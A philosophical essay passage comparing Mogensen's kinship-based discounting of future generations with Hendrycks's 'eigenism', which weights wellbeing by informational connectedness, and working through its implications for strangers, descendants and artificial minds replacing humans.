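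Mogensen (2022), in *The only ethical argument for positive δ?*, considers whether partiality could justify a higher discount rate. He notes that he cares more about his wife than about anyone else without believing that other people have a lower status. Similarly, we might care more about our children than our grandchildren, and still less about each later generation. He calls this discounting for kinship, where "kinship" means whatever family ties justify partiality, whether biological or not. Time matters only because later descendants are usually more distant relatives. This argument has the same form as the weight claim, but it bases the extra weight on lineage instead of likeness.

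Parfit dismissed the idea in less than a page, with two objections. One was that special relationships make no difference to the wrongness of inflicting grave harm. Mogensen doubts this, because most people would be far more reluctant to turn a runaway trolley towards one person to save five if the one were their own child. He is right about the child, but as McMahan objected to Williams, the lack of a special tie hardly weakens our reasons not to harm someone, so those reasons still protect distant descendants.

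Parfit's other objection is more important. Kinship adds something to the concern that we owe to everybody, so a descendant's weight should be

stranger's weight + extra weight for kinship.

The extra weight we give descendants because of our connection to them can shrink towards nothing, but their total weight should never fall below that of a living stranger. A constant discount rate eventually pushes it below that level. At 1.5 per cent a year for 500 years, one person alive now counts for as much as 1,710 descendants. Anyone who accepted this would also have to value one of her own people above 1,710 living strangers, which Mogensen considers excessive clan loyalty. He thinks the weight should plausibly never drop below about 1/500.

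The discount rate must therefore fall over time, and each generation will want to revise the plans of the one before. Some economists and philosophers consider this inconsistency irrational. Mogensen replies that it is a fault in a single person, but that successive generations are different people with different children to care about.

A discount for kinship also has a narrow scope. A Swede with no relatives in Bangladesh may have to choose between helping poor people there today and protecting those people's great-grandchildren from floods. She is related to neither group, so kinship gives her no reason to put the people alive today first. And since people have different relatives, there is no single rate at which everyone should discount the future.

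Mogensen's solution is to consider what humanity has reason to do together. He imagines that Hiroko's son Kasei, Nadezhda's daughter Nikki and a stranger called Zoya are drowning. Neither mother can save anybody alone, but together they can save two people. Neither has any special reason to prefer the other's child to Zoya, yet together they clearly have most reason to save Kasei and Nikki. Mogensen suggests that everyone alive today, acting together on something like climate change, would similarly have most reason to favour the next generation, who are our children, and less reason to favour each later one.

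Kinship may not fade at all if we consider humanity as a whole. An individual's genetic share shrinks over the generations, but unless our descendants acquire genes from elsewhere, the two-hundredth generation will descend from people alive today as completely as the next one does. There will be more steps in between, and far less of our culture will have survived, but these differences don't make the descent any less complete. Mogensen also considers whether living through the same events gives people a special tie, as fighting in the same war does, but he thinks this tie is too weak to matter much.

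The lower limit remains on the collective view, even though no living human being is a stranger to humanity. Alex Dietz pointed out to Mogensen that there could have been strangers, such as human beings whom we discovered on another planet. It is only luck that there are none, so their absence shouldn't change how steeply we discount our descendants. If kinship does fade, our most distant descendants would count for hardly more than the people on that planet, and lineage would give us almost no reason to prefer those descendants as successors.

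A limit of 1/500 still gives posterity a great deal of weight. At the present population and an average life of eighty years, about four trillion people would live in the next 40,000 years, five hundred times as many as are alive now. Mogensen accepts that we may have to make very large sacrifices for so many people. He also thinks we have a duty to be somewhat partial to closer relatives, but are permitted to be much more partial than this duty requires.

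### Connectedness times wellbeing

In June 2026 Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, published a theory that sets no lower limit. He calls it eigenism. He designed it partly for artificial minds, which people can copy, pause and merge, so that it is unclear what "self-interest" means for them, but he applies it to humans too. According to Hendrycks, a self is a pattern of information made up of memories, values, relationships and so on. Most of the pattern is in one's own head, but some of it is in other people's. To judge an outcome, you multiply each being's wellbeing by its connectedness to you and add up the results:

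S = c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + c₃w₃ + …

Here w measures how well a being's life is going, and c is its share of the credit for carrying your pattern. The formula is egoism if your own c is 1 and everyone else's is 0, and utilitarianism if every c is equal. Scheffler's prerogative lies between the two and gives extra weight only to the agent's own concerns. Hendrycks instead gives different weights to different people, and he regards these weights as the correct standard rather than a permission to depart from it.

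Several beings may carry the same part of your pattern, so Hendrycks needs a way to divide the credit. He borrows one from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. Imagine that the carriers of a trait enter an empty room one at a time, in random order. The first brings the trait into the room, and the rest add nothing new. Each of n carriers is equally likely to be first, so each gets 1/n of the credit. If the traits are independent of one another, a being's connectedness is the sum, over all the traits it carries, of

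the trait's share of your pattern ÷ the number of beings that carry it.

Suppose that 60 per cent of Ruth's pattern consists of private memories. Another 20 per cent is a childhood that she shared with her brother Sam, and the last 20 per cent is a language that she, Sam and 998 other people speak:

| | Private memories | Childhood | Language | Connectedness to Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.0002 | 0.7002 |
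| Sam | 0 | 0.10 | 0.0002 | 0.1002 |
| Each other speaker | 0 | 0 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |

The weights of all thousand people add up to 1. The language is as large a part of Ruth as the childhood, but Sam gets 500 times as much credit for the childhood because only two people carry it. If a million people spoke the language, each would get a thousandth of the credit they get for it now.

### A child and eight billion strangers

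Hendrycks estimates the weights for a typical person from things like private conversations, shared projects and life in the same household. Some of the results are:

| | Connectedness of each | Number | Connectedness together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yourself | 0.577 | 1 | 0.577 |
| Only child | 0.085 | 1 | 0.085 |
| Sibling | 0.018 | 1 | 0.018 |
| Family dog | 0.0038 | 1 | 0.0038 |
| Stranger from your culture | 7.5 × 10⁻¹² | 300 million | 0.0022 |
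| Foreign stranger | 6.3 × 10⁻¹³ | 7.8 billion | 0.0049 |
| Non-human primate | 6.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 500 million | 0.00003 |

A stranger from your own culture counts about 12 times as much as a foreign one, and a foreign stranger counts about 10 times as much as a monkey. On this theory, then, the difference between cultures matters about as much as the difference between species. Both are trivial compared with a shared life, since the dog counts for more than all 300 million strangers from your culture put together. The table offers little support for loyalty to humanity as such, because billions of others share whatever makes you human, and each of them gets a tiny fraction of the weight.

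Your child would outweigh all 7.8 billion foreign strangers together about 17 times over, and any one of them about 135 billion times over. One extra second of happiness for your child would therefore matter more than four thousand years of equal happiness for people abroad, or about fifty lifetimes. Hardly any parent believes this, however much they love their child.

Hendrycks replies that the figures are only illustrative, and he also tried two other ways of estimating connectedness. But better estimates wouldn't help much, because dividing the credit among billions of people makes each stranger's share tiny. Even if half of your pattern were common to everyone on Earth, a child with a weight of 0.085 would still outweigh a billion strangers.

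He also points out that people in need gain much more from the same help. This reply works for some large groups. The online critique *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible* objects that enjoying one meal can't matter more than feeding everyone in India. For someone who lives elsewhere, India's 1.4 billion people have a combined connectedness of about 0.0009. Feeding them would matter more than his own meal if, on average, each of them gained over 650 times as much from eating as he did. That might be true if they were all starving. But no difference in need could make up for a factor of 135 billion, so this reply can't explain why a parent should ever deny her child a small treat to save one stranger's life.

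The third reply, from Hendrycks, is that we have strong reasons not to hurt strangers, because everyone does better where people trust one another and condemn cruelty, and because people who are condemned suffer for it. This is true, but these reasons protect strangers only as long as hurting them is bad for us. They don't explain well why undiscovered cruelty is wrong, since almost the only objection left is the victim's pain, which has hardly any weight in the formula.

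### Two hundred generations later

Our descendants in the distant future can't condemn us while we are alive to mind it. Their weight depends on how much of our pattern they still carry, and Hendrycks says that every step of transmission loses some information. He therefore needs no separate discount rate. To see what this implies, suppose that each generation keeps 90 per cent of what the previous one had of us. (The figure is invented.) The table compares this with a discount for kinship that shrinks at the same speed but stops at Mogensen's limit. Each member of the present generation counts as 1:

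| Generations from now | No lower limit | Lower limit of 1/500 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 0.0052 | 0.0071 |
| 100 | 0.000027 | 0.0020 |
| 200 | 0.0000000007 | 0.0020 |

The two methods give similar answers for more than a thousand years and then diverge. Suppose we could save money by burying dangerous waste in a way that would kill a million people two hundred generations from now. This is as bad as killing 2,000 people today if we apply the limit, but less than a thousandth as bad as killing one person today if we don't.

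Hendrycks presents this decline in concern as an advantage. Some philosophers think that the number of future people makes our effects on the distant future far more important than anything we do for people alive today. Hendrycks objects that we shouldn't have to sacrifice the present for people who will be strangers to us. Many will agree with him, but in the waste case we would only have to pay for a better container, which is no great sacrifice.

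He does explain why we shouldn't ruin the future even though our policies affect who is born. If we let our institutions and infrastructure decay, he says, we neglect a continuation of ourselves, so we needn't find a particular person we have made worse off. This explanation is attractive for the next few generations. But by the two-hundredth generation, almost nothing of us is left to neglect, although our waste can still kill people alive then.

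Hendrycks also suggests that future communities may be able to reconstruct dead people from records and will prefer to revive those who behaved well. That would give us a selfish reason to use the better container. But that reason depends on technology that may never exist, and it wouldn't motivate anyone who doesn't want to be revived.

### Events and information

Eigenism appears to count likeness for its own sake. The online critic complains that if two people differ only in their favourite colour, you have more reason to care about the one who shares yours. This is less serious than it sounds, because the credit for liking blue is divided among the many people who like it. The problem is worse with rare traits. Suppose 1 per cent of your pattern is a peculiar sense of humour, and the only other person who has it is a woman in Norway whom you have never met. She would get half the credit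 for it, or 0.005, which is slightly more than all foreign strangers get between them.

Hendrycks could exclude her by applying his own mathematics strictly. In information theory, one thing carries information about another only if it helps us predict the other. A photograph of a coin carries information about how the coin landed, but another coin that happened to land the same way does not. If the Norwegian woman developed her sense of humour independently, she carries no information about yours.

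That would make eigenism a theory about lineage and shared history, not likeness. But aliens who had evolved independently would then have a connectedness of zero, even if they resembled us in every way, and their agony would count for nothing. The critic makes the same objection about any conscious being that shares no information with us. A looser interpretation would give the aliens some weight, but only to the extent that they resembled us, so their pain would still not matter in its own right.

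The theory has trouble with shared history too. The critic asks whether a man's wife would count for barely more than any other patient once she had dementia. Hendrycks says that severe dementia can erase a person's pattern and leave someone like a distant relative of who she was. But the shared history that Niko Kolodny and Thomas Hurka appeal to is what people have done and suffered together. The wife married her husband, nursed him and brought up their children, and her illness can't change that. He could go on caring for her because of those years without being mistaken about how much she remembered.

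The same distinction matters for a long line of descendants. If reasons come from information, our reasons to care about the two-hundredth generation disappear as its members forget us. If reasons come from events, the fact that each generation brought up the next still gives us a reason to favour these descendants even after they have forgotten us, though it might be only a weak one.

### Happier newcomers

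The guest commentary in AI Frontiers that warned about utilitarians at AI companies recommends eigenism instead, arguing that it would let us give moral consideration to artificial minds without letting them replace us. Hendrycks argues for this by asking whether the mayor of Chicago should sell the city's parks to buy a supercomputer that would feel thousands of times more pleasure than any human can. He says she should not, because her office exists to protect the city's own pattern of laws, memories and trust, and the machine has no part in that pattern.

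Most people would agree about the parks, but a mayor's duty to her city's residents does not depend on how much of its pattern each one carries. A refugee who arrived in Chicago last week knows none of its history. By the formula, the mayor should give the refugee's wellbeing far less weight than that of someone whose family has lived there for five generations, but doing so would betray her office.

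Hendrycks also gives a mathematical argument in an appendix. In it, a flourishing community considers adding a vast number of strangers whose lives are barely worth living. Utilitarians would have to approve if there were enough strangers. According to eigenism, the strangers carry only the generic part of the community's pattern, which every member already has. Adding them therefore shifts some of the credit for that part away from people who are better off, which lowers the community's score.

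This calculation assumes that the newcomers are worse off than the existing members, whereas people who want artificial minds to succeed us expect them to be better off. The following extension to happier newcomers is not in Hendrycks's paper, but it uses the same reasoning. Let

- N be the number of existing members, each with wellbeing h;
- M be the number of newcomers, each with wellbeing w;
- g be the generic share of the community's pattern, which everyone carries.

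Only the existing members carry the rest of the pattern. Before anyone arrives, they have all the connectedness, so the score is h. When the newcomers arrive, they take the fraction M/(N + M) of the credit for the generic part, and the score becomes

h + g × M/(N + M) × (w − h).

If w is less than h, the last bracket is negative, and this is Hendrycks's result. If w is greater than h, adding the newcomers raises the score. Now suppose that they replace the existing members completely. The distinctive part of the pattern is lost, the newcomers get all the credit for the generic part, and the score is

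g × w.

Replacement therefore beats leaving things as they are whenever w is more than h/g. If h is 10, g is 0.2 and there are vastly more newcomers than existing members, the scores are:

| Newcomers' wellbeing | Nobody arrives | Newcomers join | Newcomers replace everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8.2 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| 30 | 10 | 14 | 6 |
| 100 | 10 | 28 | 20 |

So eigenism allows replacement, but only for a larger gain in wellbeing than utilitarianism requires, here a fivefold increase. The artificial beings in Frank Hong's example have a hundred times as much wellbeing as humans, so they would easily meet that threshold. The number of newcomers makes no difference to the last column. A single blissful machine that carried the whole generic part would be as good a replacement as a trillion of them.

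Letting the newcomers join is always better than replacement if their wellbeing is the same in both cases. In the table, keeping the original community is worth 8 points. But suppose humans use up resources, and living alongside them would reduce each newcomer's wellbeing from 100 to 50. The newcomers would then score 20 by replacing everyone and only 18 by joining. Hendrycks could say that g is much smaller. In his estimates for an individual, strangers hold about 0.7 per cent of the total between them, and with g at that level the newcomers would have to be about 140 times as well off. That multiple would be lower if they had learned from everything humans ever wrote and so carried more than the generic part. If they carried the entire pattern, any improvement in wellbeing would be enough.

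Hendrycks would prefer artificial minds to enter society slowly, through particular roles and friendships, and would restrict their autonomy until they had. This is sensible advice for people who want to live alongside such minds, but it doesn't protect humanity permanently. The more history these minds shared with us, the less reason the formula would give us to object to their eventually replacing us.

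Under the same equation, creating a great many miserable people counts as an improvement if they are slightly less miserable than everyone else. If the existing members have a wellbeing of −10 and many more are added at −9, the score rises from −10 to −9.8. The critic makes this objection too.

### Love as enlarged self-concern

Hendrycks comes close to accepting the charge of narcissism. He says that caring for others is what self-interest looks like once we realise how far we extend, and he sums up one of his claims as "Love is enlarged self-concern." Brink also extended self-concern to friends, and Whiting's objection that the other person's good has to become part of mine before it moves me applies to both of them. The critic also asks us to suppose we discovered that each of us is an indivisible soul, so that nobody's self extends into anyone else. Hendrycks's reasoning would then imply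 that we should care only about ourselves. But a mother who learned this would have just as much reason to feed her baby as before.

A partialist could keep the formula and give up this explanation. In the term for your daughter, w is *her* wellbeing, not your pleasure in it, and only the weight c refers to you. The partialist could say that c measures how close the two of you are, and that closeness is a reason to care about her for her own sake. That would meet Whiting's objection, but the partialist would still have to explain why carrying information about someone is the kind of closeness that matters. The case of the wife with dementia suggests that it isn't.

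The formula still has a narcissistic side, because you can raise the score by making other people carry more of you. The father who forces his daughter through years of piano lessons she hates is an example. While he is alive, the lessons mostly shift credit for his playing from him to her, but they matter more after he dies. Suppose that without the lessons she would carry 10 per cent of his pattern and have a wellbeing of 10, which gives a score of 1. With them, she would carry 12 per cent and have a wellbeing of 9, which gives 1.08. By the formula, he should insist on the lessons even though they make her life worse.

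Hendrycks would object to a world of copies. He thinks a society is better when its members are distinctive, and Chicago might gain more from an original footballer than from another pianist. That gives the city a reason to value the daughter's originality, but under the formula her father's own concern for her depends on how much of him she carries.

People who applied the formula to their descendants could make the same mistake. They would have reason to make those descendants keep more of the old language, religion and habits, even if the descendants would be happier without them. A successor that kept a fifth more of our traits would score higher as long as this reduced its wellbeing by less than a sixth. If we learned that some ancient people had deliberately made us a tenth less happy so that we would go on worshipping their gods, we would not conclude that they had cared about us.
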